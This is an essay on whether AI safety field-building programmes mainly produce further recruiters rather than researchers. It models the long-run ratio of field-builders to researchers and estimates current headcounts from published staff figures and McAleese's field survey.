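# Do AI Safety Recruiters Mainly Produce More Recruiters?

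## What is the pyramid objection?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked on the problem full time in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. Part of that growth came from field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people who may work on AI safety. A field-builder is anyone whose main job is field-building, such as a group organiser, a training programme employee or a grantmaker who funds such work. Direct work is the research and policy work itself.

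Some graduates of AI safety courses and fellowships go on to organise, staff and promote such programmes. Critics think this looks like a pyramid scheme. In its simplest form, their objection is that if everyone recruits, nobody does the work people are recruited to do. No one claims that everyone in the field recruits, so the dispute is over how close the field comes to that extreme.

### From student group to job

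A second-year computer science student who has begun to worry about AI might join the AI safety group at her university. Its organisers are students too, and they may get money and advice from Kairos, a field-building organisation, or a grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Next she takes an online course from BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient also funds. She then tries research through SPAR, a remote programme run by Kairos, under a mentor, who is a researcher supervising trainees, usually alongside their own research. If that goes well, she applies to MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with AI safety mentors for about twelve weeks and is one of Coefficient's biggest grantees. After MATS she looks for a job. People in the field call this sequence the pipeline.

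Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that her team at Coefficient, which funds field-building under the name "capacity-building", gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly with AI in mind. The team has eleven staff, a third of the people who make AI grants at Coefficient.

Some people do follow the route to the kind of career the funders pay for. Adam Kaufman, whose story Bergal collected, joined a reading group of the Harvard AI Safety Team and met Buck Shlegeris of the research organisation Redwood Research at a retreat. He then applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood and has worked there since.

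Ryan Kidd took many of the same steps but ended up co-leading MATS. During a physics PhD he co-organised his university's group for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and through which many people came to AI safety. He completed an introductory AI safety course, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes, and entered the MATS pilot, where he sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme. The organisers invited him to join them, and he has been a co-lead since late 2022. A critic could call this a small example of the pyramid, since a programme that trains researchers turned one of its trainees into a director. But Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS has contributed to a huge amount of research he is glad exists, and that any rule of thumb against working there in its early days now looks mistaken.

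Organisers also sometimes move into safety research. Gabriel Wu used to direct the Harvard group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. A count taken while he was director would have included him only as a field-builder.

### The multiplier argument

People go into field-building because of the multiplier argument. Bergal compares spending a little time on direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. The second option is probably better, because it adds a whole career to your own and so almost doubles your lifetime impact.

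Simple algebra shows when recruiting is worth the time. Let *v* be the value of your own lifetime of direct work, *t* the fraction of your career that you spend on persuasion, *p* the chance that you bring in a friend who would not otherwise have come, and *w* the value of the friend's career. Recruiting yields (1 − *t*)*v* + *pw*, and doing only direct work yields *v*. Recruiting is better when *pw* > *tv*. For an equally able friend, *w* = *v*, so the condition is *p* > *t*. Ten months of a forty-year career is about 2%, so a chance of success of about 2% would be enough to break even. With certain success the total is 1.98*v*, which explains Bergal's "almost".

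Bergal names two premises, one about how good your own direct work would have been and the other about how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are. The evidence for the two is very different. For the second, she has surveys that her team ran in 2020 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that her team funded among the four main influences on their careers, and a quarter named a university group. Bergal herself cautions that field-building organisations supplied some of the respondents, that the funder ran the survey, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022.

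A further difficulty matters most for the pyramid objection. The survey's respondents included staff of field-building organisations, so a recruit who became a recruiter counts as a success just as one who became a researcher does. The survey is decent evidence that the programmes change careers, but it doesn't break down which careers people moved into.

The other premise concerns the value of the direct work that field-builders give up. Bergal says she has no rigorous way to make the comparison, but she has a strong intuition that many of the marginal hires at places such as Redwood, METR, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams could found a leading field-building organisation or help set its strategy early on, and would do more good that way.

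80,000 Hours illustrates the argument with BlueDot, which has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time AI safety roles. If its courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, though a modest one. The figure of nearly 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the same guide's estimate that the whole field had "over a thousand" people in 2025. Either BlueDot's alumni make up most of the field, or the field has grown a great deal since, or the two counts define an AI safety role differently. Again, the figures don't separate alumni who do research from those who run courses.

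The multiplier argument assumes that the friend goes into *direct work*. If the friend recruits instead, *w* is only a share of the value of the research done by whomever the friend brings in. If that person also recruits, the value depends on the people they recruit in turn. Recruiters who recruit recruiters can still be worth having if enough people in the chain go into research, and the long-run ratio of researchers to field-builders depends on how many do.

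### Where the objection comes from

The worry arose inside effective altruism, and concerned donations as much as careers. *EA risks falling into a meta trap*, a post on the movement's forum, explains the appeal of working one level up. If a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation does a lot of good, then a gift to a group that claims to raise many dollars for the foundation from each dollar it receives should do even more. Likewise, if one committed person is valuable, recruiting more such people looks better still. But this reasoning has no natural stopping point, because the argument for recruiting people instead of doing the work directly also seems to favor recruiting more recruiters.

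In *Bad omens in current community building*, Hawking (2022) applied the objection to student groups. Hawking remarked that people could take up community building, the movement's usual term for field-building, within six months of first hearing of effective altruism. Some student group leaders had known the ideas for only months but had significant resources and instructions to grow. Hawking described organisers who read introductory talks from scripts and logged conversations with students in the kind of database that sales teams use. One organiser admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make those moves.

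Hawking imagined two newcomers. Alice criticises the arguments at her first session, is thanked but gets no answers, and leaves unimpressed. Bob arrives without much direction in life and is delighted to find it there. An organiser whose employer hopes for ten more highly engaged members will be tempted to talk to Bob about becoming an organiser, and to let Alice go. Over time, Hawking feared, "community builders will beget other community builders", who like the same methods and attract the same sort of person. Growth makes this worse, because an organiser who produces ten committed members a year, two of them able to do the same, will soon be responsible for most of the movement's growth.

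Hawking's complaint differs from the plain objection. Eight of the ten recruits in Hawking's example do something other than organise, so the problem is that recruiting brings in the wrong workers, not that it leaves a shortage. Hawking also made an exception for AI safety, saying that one person who actually works on the problem is worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who only think it important. The 2022 post is therefore a weaker precedent for the charge against AI safety than its tone suggests, though its account of how recruiters select people like themselves still applies reasonably well.

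Others in the movement disliked its growing inward focus but didn't compare it to a pyramid scheme. Jonas V proposed replacing the phrase "community building" with "talent development" because the old name sounded too "inward-focused". Commenters on *There is no separate community building track* debated whether professional organisers should spend a fifth of their time on direct work, an early, mild version of the demand that field-builders do research first. By 2026 "pyramid scheme" had become a familiar nickname for the multiplier argument among people who partly accept it.

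### How like a pyramid scheme is it?

In consumer-protection law, a pyramid scheme is a business whose participants pay to join and earn their rewards mainly by recruiting others rather than by selling a product to outsiders. Having a product is no defence if the rewards come from recruitment. The scheme must eventually fail because it runs out of people to recruit. If each participant must bring in six more, the thirteenth layer alone needs about 13 billion people. Most participants lose money to those at the top.

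Money in a pyramid scheme flows upward from the newest recruits, whereas in AI safety it flows from philanthropists through programmes to trainees. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that personal grants let him stop worrying about whether AI safety work was financially responsible. Recruits buy nothing, but they do give their time, and some of it is hard to recover. 80,000 Hours warns that field-building experience counts for relatively little outside AI safety, and that people move more easily from direct work into field-building than back again.

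AI safety recruiters do not earn commissions. A student who invites someone to a reading group gets no share of her salary if she later graduates from MATS and finds a job. But field-builders do draw salaries, which depend on funders who want to see careers change, so a programme that produces many committed graduates has a better case for its next grant. This gives field-builders an incentive to recruit, but university departments that need enrolments have one too, and we do not consider them fraudulent.

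The field does have a product, since AI safety papers appear regularly at the main machine-learning conferences and governments have set up institutes that work on the subject. Insiders disagree sharply about how much this work is worth. One commenter under Bergal's post thinks most current alignment work is useless, but adds that most work in any field is. Someone who holds that view should find the pyramid comparison more apt than most people do, since a chain of recruiting that ends in worthless research is not much better than one that never ends. But this is an objection to the research, and it would apply even if the field had no recruiters.

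The hardest feature to judge is whether recruits are wrong about their prospects. The official advice is fairly candid. 80,000 Hours tells readers that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants and that only a small fraction have what employers want. Another commenter under Bergal's post reports that Kairos has tried to word its decision emails so that people who may be better suited to other work consider it, without discouraging those who take a rejection too hard. Hawking's scripts point the other way, as does the fact that a series of courses, each leading to the next, can look like a route to a job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on thirteen people, with an average of fifteen years' professional experience, who called entering the field their most complicated career change. The sample is small, and the post allows that the nature of the field and of the roles they sought may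 explain part of the difficulty. It shows that entering the field is hard, but not that anyone lied about it.

The comparison with a pyramid scheme is strongest for latecomers. One round of a three-month fellowship for people seeking policy roles, run by the research organisation IAPS, drew thousands of applications, according to 80,000 Hours, so the organisers can have accepted only a small fraction. One round doesn't show a trend, and a large number of applications need not mean that places are disappearing, because a fellowship attracts more applicants as it becomes well known. Still, someone competing with thousands of others faces longer odds than someone who applied when few people had heard of the field, and the growth of recruitment earlier in the pipeline is presumably one reason. As in a pyramid scheme, recruits also bring in further recruits. But the last people to join a pyramid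 scheme are mathematically certain to lose, whereas late entrants to AI safety lose only if research posts, and the money for them, grow more slowly than the number of applicants.

### Three complaints under one name

People who use the phrase "pyramid scheme" may mean that too many graduates become field-builders, that too few research posts exist, or that field-builders judge their success by recruitment. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false, and each has its own evidence.

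Defenders first answer the claim about graduates by saying that most trainees go into research. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and the field-building organisation Constellation estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows of other kinds. Most participants in the Pathfinder Fellowship have also gone into research roles, even though Kairos set it up to help students build university groups. Both claims come from organisations with field-building posts to fill, which have reason to stress how few people want them. The estimate also counts people by what they train for, and a research fellow can still end up running a fellowship, as Kidd did.

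The objection that there are too few posts concerns how many people research organisations can take on, so it could hold even in a field with hardly any recruiters. BlueDot's seven staff, for example, are a negligible share of any workforce, but by reaching 7,000 people they can add more applicants than a large, inefficient team would. Efficient field-building therefore weakens the first complaint and strengthens this one. However, a long queue for jobs is ambiguous evidence of a shortage of posts. Hawking noted in 2022 that jobs in effective altruism were massively oversubscribed while leaders still complained of missing talent, and that they wanted government experts and managers more than AI specialists. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that hundreds of people now apply for AI safety jobs, but only a few are good enough, and those few get several offers. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety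 Talent Pipelines* instead attributes the problem to a "leaky" pipeline and a job market that fails to match skilled candidates to roles. If that is right, better matching would help more than adding posts.

The two complaints can also be linked. A trainee who can't find a research post may take a job at a training programme, since she knows the field and the programme's staff know her. A large number of field-builders would then result from a shortage of research posts, and persuading people not to recruit would not fix that shortage.

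Hawking's complaint is about measurement, and it would matter even if there were plenty of posts and few field-builders. Hawking invoked Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A group can easily tell whether it gained committed members over a year, but it is very hard to tell whether it put off its best potential critic. 80,000 Hours lists fast, concrete feedback as an advantage of field-building, because organisers can survey the people they reach, improve the next round, and go from a pilot to hundreds of participants within a year or two. That speed also makes growth a tempting measure, since the research those participants may one day do gives no feedback that quickly.

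The published evaluations improve on Hawking's headcount. Bergal's survey covers careers, and BlueDot's figures include jobs as well as course places. But neither measures the value of the work done in those jobs, which the multiplier argument needs. The dispute continues in effective altruism at large. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) objects to the "growth-centric" approach of the Centre for Effective Altruism and argues that it should first ask whether the movement embodies its own principles. AI safety has a more concrete test, which is whether the people it recruits go on to do useful direct work. A programme that counted only those people would have much less reason to prefer Bob to Alice.

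## When does a chain of recruitment end in research?

When a recruit becomes a field-builder, her value depends on the whole chain of people who come after her. We can trace that chain to its end with a small model, built for illustration and not fitted to data on AI safety.

Suppose a field consists of field-builders and researchers, where "researchers" includes people who do policy work. Field-builders recruit everyone who joins, and each recruits the same number of people per year. A fixed fraction of recruits become field-builders and the rest become researchers. People leave both jobs at the same rate.

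Suppose the field has 100 field-builders and 900 researchers. Each year, each field-builder recruits five people, one recruit in ten becomes a field-builder and the rest become researchers, and a tenth of each original group leaves. In the first year, the field gains 50 field-builders and 450 researchers and loses 10 and 90. It ends the year with 140 field-builders and 1,260 researchers, still nine researchers per field-builder. If each field-builder had recruited ten people instead of five, the totals would have been 190 and 1,710, with the same ratio.

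### The long-run ratio

Let *O* be the number of field-builders (organisers) and *R* the number of researchers. Each field-builder brings in *r* people a year. The recruiter share *f* is the fraction of recruits who become field-builders, and *d* is the rate at which people leave. The yearly rates of change, marked with a prime, are

*O*′ = (*rf* − *d*)*O*

*R*′ = *r*(1 − *f*)*O* − *dR*

To find the balance between the two groups, let *x* = *R*/*O*. Then

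*x*′ = *R*′/*O* − *x*(*O*′/*O*) = *r*(1 − *f*) − *dx* − *x*(*rf* − *d*) = *r*[(1 − *f*) − *fx*]

The terms in *dx* cancel. The ratio stops changing when *fx* = 1 − *f*, so in the long run

*R*/*O* = (1 − *f*)/*f*

The field's long-run mix doesn't depend on *r* or *d*. The same proportion of each group leaves, so departures don't alter the mix, and the field gradually comes to resemble its recruits. Faster recruiting only makes this happen sooner, which matters for a young field.

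With *f* = 0.1, the field ends up with nine researchers per field-builder. With *f* = 0.5 the numbers are equal, and with *f* = 0.9 there are nine field-builders per researcher. *The Meta Trap*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of something close to the last case, a movement that is very good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at helping anyone.

The top-heavy field would expand very quickly, though. Starting from 900 field-builders and 100 researchers, with the same five recruits per field-builder, it would have 540 researchers a year later. The balanced field above added only 40% to its researchers in that time. So if *r* never fell, the top-heavy field would eventually have more researchers than the balanced one. But *r* has to fall at some point, because a field runs out of willing recruits, as a pyramid scheme does. The long-run ratio doesn't depend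 on *r* staying constant, so the field would still be top-heavy when growth ended.

An *f* of zero doesn't work either, because the number of field-builders grows only if *rf* is greater than *d*. If each field-builder recruits five people a year and a tenth of people leave each year, at least 2% of recruits must become field-builders or the chain dies out.

### Recruits who find no post

So far we have assumed that every recruit finds a job in the field. Now suppose that a fraction *a* become researchers, a fraction *f* become field-builders, and the rest become neither. Replacing 1 − *f* with *a* in the equations gives a long-run ratio of *a* researchers to *f* field-builders.

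| Recruits who become field-builders (*f*) | Recruits who become researchers (*a*) | Recruits who become neither | Researchers per field-builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 2 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 3 |
| 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.5 |

In the last row, only one recruit in ten becomes a field-builder, yet the field has two field-builders for each researcher. That ratio is higher than in the fourth row, where three times as many recruits become field-builders. Showing that few graduates go on to recruit therefore answers only half of the objection.

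The two fractions can also make each other worse. In the fifth row, 60 of every 100 recruits find nothing. If ten of those 60 accept jobs at training programmes, *f* doubles to 20% and the ratio halves to 1.5. And if research organisations can open only a limited number of posts a year, *r* matters after all, because doubling the number of recruits halves *a*.

*Now what?*, a post on field-building, describes the experience of people in the "neither" column. Some graduates of BlueDot's course found it very hard to get into MATS or similar programmes, and a couple of them lost interest in AI safety because earlier stages of the pipeline had made the route look easier than it was. These cases date from two or three years before the post, but conversations with more recent graduates suggested that the problem remained. These few anecdotes can show that *a* is below one but not by how much.

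Other recruits leave for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful and which critics consider harmful. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter from MATS guesses that one new safety researcher of median ability offsets about a hundred new capabilities researchers, and thinks that ten would not be a crazy figure. If either number is right, losing some recruits to capabilities work does little harm. Another commenter doubts the premise, because some alignment research may itself speed up capabilities without solving the harder problem of aligning much smarter systems. The ratio *a*/*f* can't settle this because it leaves out recruits who go into capabilities work.

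### Other fields with the same problem

Universities face a similar choice, because new scientists can teach the next generation or do research. *Some Aspects of the Allocation of Scientific Effort Between Teaching and Research* (Intriligator and Smith, 1966) models how to divide new PhDs between the two. *On One Aspect of Science Policy Based on An Uncertain Model* (Lee and Leitmann, 1997) uses equations of the same form as those above, with teachers in place of field-builders, and allows some new scientists to enter neither career. In one simulation, the target is 120 research scientists alongside about 100 teaching scientists.

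That is a top-heavy field by the standards of the pyramid objection, but few people would object to it, partly because teaching is useful to students who never become scientists. An AI safety course may also do some good for people who then go back to their old jobs, though its funders mostly pay for the ones who stay in AI safety.

Lee and Leitmann also let teachers and researchers leave at different rates. The long-run ratio then becomes *ra*/(*rf* + *d*ᴿ − *d*ᴼ), where *d*ᴿ and *d*ᴼ are the exit rates of researchers and field-builders, provided the denominator is positive. Suppose *f* is 0.1, *a* is 0.9, and researchers leave at 20% a year against 10% for field-builders. The ratio falls from 9 to 7.5 if each field-builder recruits five people a year, and to 4.5 if each recruits one. 80,000 Hours warns that field-building experience counts for little elsewhere, which gives some reason to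 expect field-builders to stay longer. That would leave fewer researchers per field-builder than *a*/*f*.

Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) measured a chain like this in American engineering departments. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* borrows the reproductive number from epidemiology, where it means the number of people one infected person infects. The paper estimates that the average engineering professor produces 8.1 PhDs over a twenty-year career. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those graduates can replace the professor, so a graduate's chance of a tenure-track post is about 12%. In the model's terms, *f* is about 0.12, and about seven graduates go elsewhere for each one who becomes a professor.

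Whether those seven count towards *a* depends on what you think a PhD is for. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* recounts an article by Beryl Lieff Benderly that accused the scientific establishment of exploiting young scientists in a "Ponzi" scheme. She was complaining that scientists had poor career prospects, not that too many become professors. A minority of the article's online commenters replied that life-science PhDs have very high employment rates, though not always in academia. The two sides could agree on every figure and still disagree about *a*, because Benderly's side counts only permanent scientific posts while the commenters count any job. The same problem arises in AI safety when graduates take, say, ordinary engineering jobs at AI companies.

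### What a recruit is worth

The model can also put a number on the value of a friend who might become a recruiter. Let *N* be the number of researchers who eventually result from one recruit, including the recruit herself if she becomes one. With probability *a* she is a researcher. With probability *f* she is a field-builder, who brings in *r*/*d* people over an average career, and each of them is worth another *N*. So *N* = *a* + *f*(*r*/*d*)*N*, which gives

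*N* = *a*/(1 − *fr*/*d*)

as long as *fr* is less than *d*. If it is greater, the chain grows without limit until people run out.

With eight recruits per career, roughly the engineering figure, and *f* = 0.1, one recruit leads to 4.5 researchers if *a* is 0.9 and half a researcher if *a* is 0.1. The first result is much better than the single researcher expected under the multiplier argument. If *a* is zero, *N* is zero, however long the chain becomes. Recruits who would have joined anyway shouldn't count, and if that describes half of the eight, excluding them lowers the 4.5 to 1.5.

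If a recruit adds only half a researcher on average, the break-even chance of success for ten months of persuasion rises to about 4%, from about 2% when the friend was certain to do research. Recruiting can therefore be worthwhile for an individual even in a field with as many recruiters as researchers, provided the later researchers arrive in time to be useful.

### What the model leaves out

Each move like Gabriel Wu's, from running a student group to doing safety research, shifts the balance towards research. With *f* = *a* = 0.5, the ratio is one if nobody changes jobs. If field-builders move into research after five years on average and each recruits five people a year, the ratio rises only to about 1.2, because new field-builders soon far outnumber those who switch. If each recruits one a year, it rises to about 2.3. At that slower rate of recruitment, the same rate of movement from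 research to field-building would instead lower it to about 0.6. Wu's route weakens the objection only if enough people follow it, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is easier to move from direct work to field-building than the reverse.

Researchers also recruit. Buck Shlegeris told Bergal that he encourages Redwood's staff to spend some time on field-building and plans to do a lot of it himself. Research attracts people even when researchers aren't trying to recruit. *How valuable is movement growth?*, a working paper from the Centre for Effective Altruism's Global Priorities Project, argues that direct work demonstrates commitment and makes an area more credible by showing that useful work is possible there.

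If recruits who come through researchers choose careers in the same proportions as everyone else, the ratio remains *a*/*f*. But they probably lean towards research, since they joined because of it. In the field with five recruits per field-builder and a ratio of one, the ratio would rise to 1.25 if each researcher attracted one extra researcher every two years. This weakens the objection and also means that field-builders are not responsible for everyone who joins.

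Counting mentors' time weakens the defenders' case. If 300 of the 900 researchers in the first example each spend a day a week supervising trainees, that is 60 full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full working time). The field then has 840 FTE of research and 160 of training and recruitment, and the ratio falls from nine to 5.25. This correction is too large, because trainees do real projects, so some of the supervision produces research. But a headcount that ignores mentoring understates the share of work that goes to training and recruitment. Headcounts can also overstate that share. Bergal points out that full-time students started MATS and that people run many successful projects alongside their main jobs.

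Lastly, the model treats all recruits as equally good, as the multiplier argument does. Suppose the 100 field-builders in the first example would have been twice as good at research as the 900 researchers. Then the field loses 18% of its potential research by having them recruit, although they are only 10% of its people. The loss is much smaller if they would have been poor researchers, or wouldn't have done research at all. Rachel Weinberg, another person whose story Bergal collected, took a semester off university to study AI safety and decided that research didn't interest her. She later founded The Curve, a conference on AI, and it would be a mistake to count her as a researcher lost to recruitment.

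The quality of the researchers also matters. One commenter under Bergal's post expects that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will permanently lag behind AI systems at AI research. Leaving that half out would halve *a* and therefore the ratio. Another commenter replies that very little of the field's impact comes from research and most comes from helping people understand AI and what is at stake. On that view, some field-building is itself part of the field's output, which a count of researchers understates. Both commenters are guessing, and their guesses imply very different estimates of how top-heavy the field is.

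*Now what?* argues that field-builders who have never seen one of their own research ideas fail make decisions whose consequences fall on others, so nobody corrects their errors. This problem gets worse with each generation. If each generation of recruiters were only 80% as good as the last at spotting researchers, the fifth generation after the founders would be about a third as good as the founders. Nobody has measured such a decline, and a recruiter might reverse it by spending a year doing research.

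### Layers of recruiters

*Community in six hours*, a satire on the effective altruism forum, proposes that community builders produce more community builders. It suggests calling the people who invite them on retreats community builder builders, and their funders form a further layer. Such layers exist, but you can learn very little from their number about whether recruitment leads to research. In a field where *f* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.9, the tenth generation of researchers has ten generations of recruiters above it, and the field still has nine researchers per field-builder. If one organiser recruits fifty people and none of them finds a research post, there is only one layer and no research.

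Layers matter if something, such as judgment about research, is lost at each one. Otherwise the objection depends only on *f* and *a*, and a programme can estimate both by asking its graduates what they do now. 80,000 Hours claims in *Building the field of AI safety* that most people with the right skills gravitate towards research or policy, which implies that *f* is small among those people. Even if that is true, *a* could also be small if most recruits lack the right skills or can't find anyone to hire them.

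## How many field-builders are there for each researcher?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers, so any estimate of the current ratio has to come from headcounts. The most detailed is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that about 600 FTEs work on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical AI safety (policy, governance and advocacy). His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

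Neither figure separates field-builders from everyone else. Some training organisations are counted among the technical researchers, the field's largest philanthropic funder is counted among the non-technical ones, and several well-known field-building organisations are left out. To get a ratio, we have to reclassify the people in the wrong category and add the missing ones.

### How McAleese counted

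McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated each one's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, making what he calls "an intuitive guess". For the big AI companies, he used research agendas and published output, and counted only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

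His totals mostly match his tables. The rows of the technical table add up to 629 FTEs, and subtracting the 25 at organisations he marks as closed in 2024 leaves the 604 he gives for 2025. The non-technical rows add up to 489, a little short of the 500 in his summary. The calculations below use 604 and 489.

The estimate of growth since 2022 is less reliable. McAleese's trend line for non-technical work rises about 30% a year, which would have turned 100 people into about 220 by 2025, so most of the rise to 500 probably comes from a longer list of organisations. He also assumes that every organisation has always had its present headcount, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. Because of this assumption, his data can't show whether the share of field-builders has risen or fallen.

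Readers offered corrections, mostly upwards. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, said his group had about 18 technical FTEs, not ten. But a member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs on the list, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The broadest correction came from a reader who noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all risen since his 2022 post. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing many now, and the true technical total could be 50–100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his method. The old version had each organisation start with one person and grow steadily. The new one counts each at full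 size from the start, which raises the figures for past years without affecting 2025. Part of the increase therefore comes from the new method rather than from missing people, so 100% is best read as an upper limit.

### Trainers on the list of researchers

Four of the organisations on McAleese's technical list mainly train or host other people. He lists 20 FTEs at MATS, 18 at Constellation, 30 at Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, and 10 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which provides office space and programmes. Together they have 78 of the 604 active FTEs, or about 13%.

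Some of the 78 do research. Apart Research describes its work as "field-building and research", and by November 2025 its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. One of these, a benchmark of manipulative design in language models, was among the few papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But Apart had only about four full-time staff at the time. McAleese's table at first listed it twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, before he settled on 30. If the other 26 are fellows, they should be counted as researchers and only the four staff as field-builders.

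MATS staff are harder to classify. MATS's job description, *Research Manager*, lists talking to fellows and mentors about their projects, giving feedback on papers and sometimes joining a research team in a supporting role. Someone who did the same work at Redwood or Anthropic would probably be counted as research staff. But the fellows and mentors decide what to study, and MATS exists to train the fellows, so its staff better fit the definition of field-builders.

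Constellation calls itself an independent research centre, but it mostly describes supporting other people's research, along with providing events and office space for outside organisations. According to its staff page, its programme managers run its Astra Fellowship and support Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal names MATS, Constellation and LISA among her team's biggest grantees, so the main funder of field-building also treats them as field-builders.

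A few smaller entries also may not belong with the researchers. The technical list includes five FTEs at Harvard's AI safety student team and five at PIBBSS, which is best known for a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. The non-technical list has 15 at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, under "research", although its staff mostly make grants. The Centre for the Governance of AI, listed with 40, runs fellowships too, so a strict count would also move some of its staff. It's unclear how many, so it's simplest to leave all 40 with the researchers.

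### The organisations that are missing

McAleese's lists omit BlueDot, Kairos, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the engineering bootcamp ARENA, the Tarbell fellowship for journalists and the ERA research fellowship. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the research field, but it excludes most of the people the pyramid objection is about.

80,000 Hours is the largest field-building organisation with a published staff figure. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports that it had reached 50 primary staff, of whom 12 work on advising, the job board and headhunting, 15 on operations, and most of the rest on the podcast, videos, website and marketing. The organisation also covers other causes, but it has narrowed its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence. A critic could therefore reasonably count all 50 as field-builders, while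 a defender might count only the 12 who deal directly with careers and vacancies.

Two others have grown so fast that the date of the count matters. BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* described a team of seven that planned to expand to San Francisco in 2026, and its *About us* later gave a team of 20, with plans to reach 50 within a year. Kairos (2026) had three people in January 2026, now has 12, and aims to have 18 by the end of the year. MATS may have grown as well, since McAleese guessed 20 employees and MATS's *Head of People*, another job description, mentions about 45. Some of that gap may be due to error in McAleese's guess.

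The table below collects these figures. Its last two columns give the lowest and highest defensible number of field-builders at each organisation.

| Organisation | McAleese's count | Own staff figure | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 20 | about 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Constellation | 18 | – | 18 | 18 |
| LISA | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Apart Research | 30 | about 4 | 4 | 30 |
| 80,000 Hours | not listed | 50 | 12 | 50 |
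| BlueDot | not listed | 7, later 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Kairos | not listed | 3, later 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Coefficient's capacity-building team | part of 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| PIBBSS | 5 | – | 0 | 5 |
| Harvard student team | 5 | – | 0 | 5 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, ARENA, Tarbell, ERA and others | not listed | – | 0 | 50 (assumed) |
| Total | | | 85 | 256 |

The 50 in the second-to-last row is a guess, because staff totals for these organisations are hard to find and some of their people work on causes other than AI.

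### Between four and eighteen

The highest ratio of researchers to field-builders comes from using the smallest number of field-builders and the largest plausible number of researchers. Subtracting the 78 FTEs at the four training organisations from the 604 technical FTEs leaves 526, which the most generous correction doubles to 1,052. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's 15 from the 489 non-technical FTEs leaves another 474. That makes 1,526 people doing direct work and 85 field-builders, or about 18 to one.

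The lowest ratio comes from leaving McAleese's guesses as they are and also counting PIBBSS and the Harvard team as field-builders. That gives 990 research FTEs (516 technical and 474 non-technical) and 256 field-builders, or about 3.9 researchers per field-builder. This compares field-builders in 2026 with researchers in 2025, so it's a little unfair to the field. If the number of researchers has grown by a quarter since then, the ratio is nearer five.

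Neither extreme is very likely. A fairer estimate uses figures from as close to the same date as possible. Moving only the four training organisations and Open Philanthropy out of the research count leaves exactly 1,000 researchers. The field-building count comes to 123, using McAleese's numbers for MATS, Constellation and LISA, Apart's own figure of four, all 50 people at 80,000 Hours, the earlier figures for BlueDot and Kairos, and the 11 grantmakers. That gives about eight researchers per field-builder, or about six after adding the assumed 50 people at the missing organisations.

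Around the end of 2025, there were probably six to eight people doing direct work for each field-builder, and field-builders made up roughly an eighth of the field. The field was not top-heavy in the sense of the last section, where the worst case had nine field-builders for each researcher. But a headcount covers only the people working in the field now, and the long-run ratio depends on what new recruits choose and what jobs they can get. A critic who thinks that only technical research matters would count only about two researchers per field-builder in the least favourable case.

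### What would move the estimate

A large error in the count of company safety teams could change the ratio substantially. McAleese estimates that these teams have 90 technical people across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If the true number were three times as high, the ratio would rise from eight to nearly ten, but ten extra people at Google DeepMind would barely change it.

Including trainees would change the ratio even more. Kairos and Constellation estimate that there will be about 2,000 research fellows in 2026. If each worked full time for twelve weeks, they would add up to roughly 460 FTEs over the year, and counting them as researchers would bring the ratio to about 12. This overstates their contribution, because some fellowships are part-time (SPAR alone expects well over 500 trainees in its current round) and a beginner's project is worth less than a senior researcher's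 work. But fellows do much of the field's research, and a list of staff leaves most of them out.

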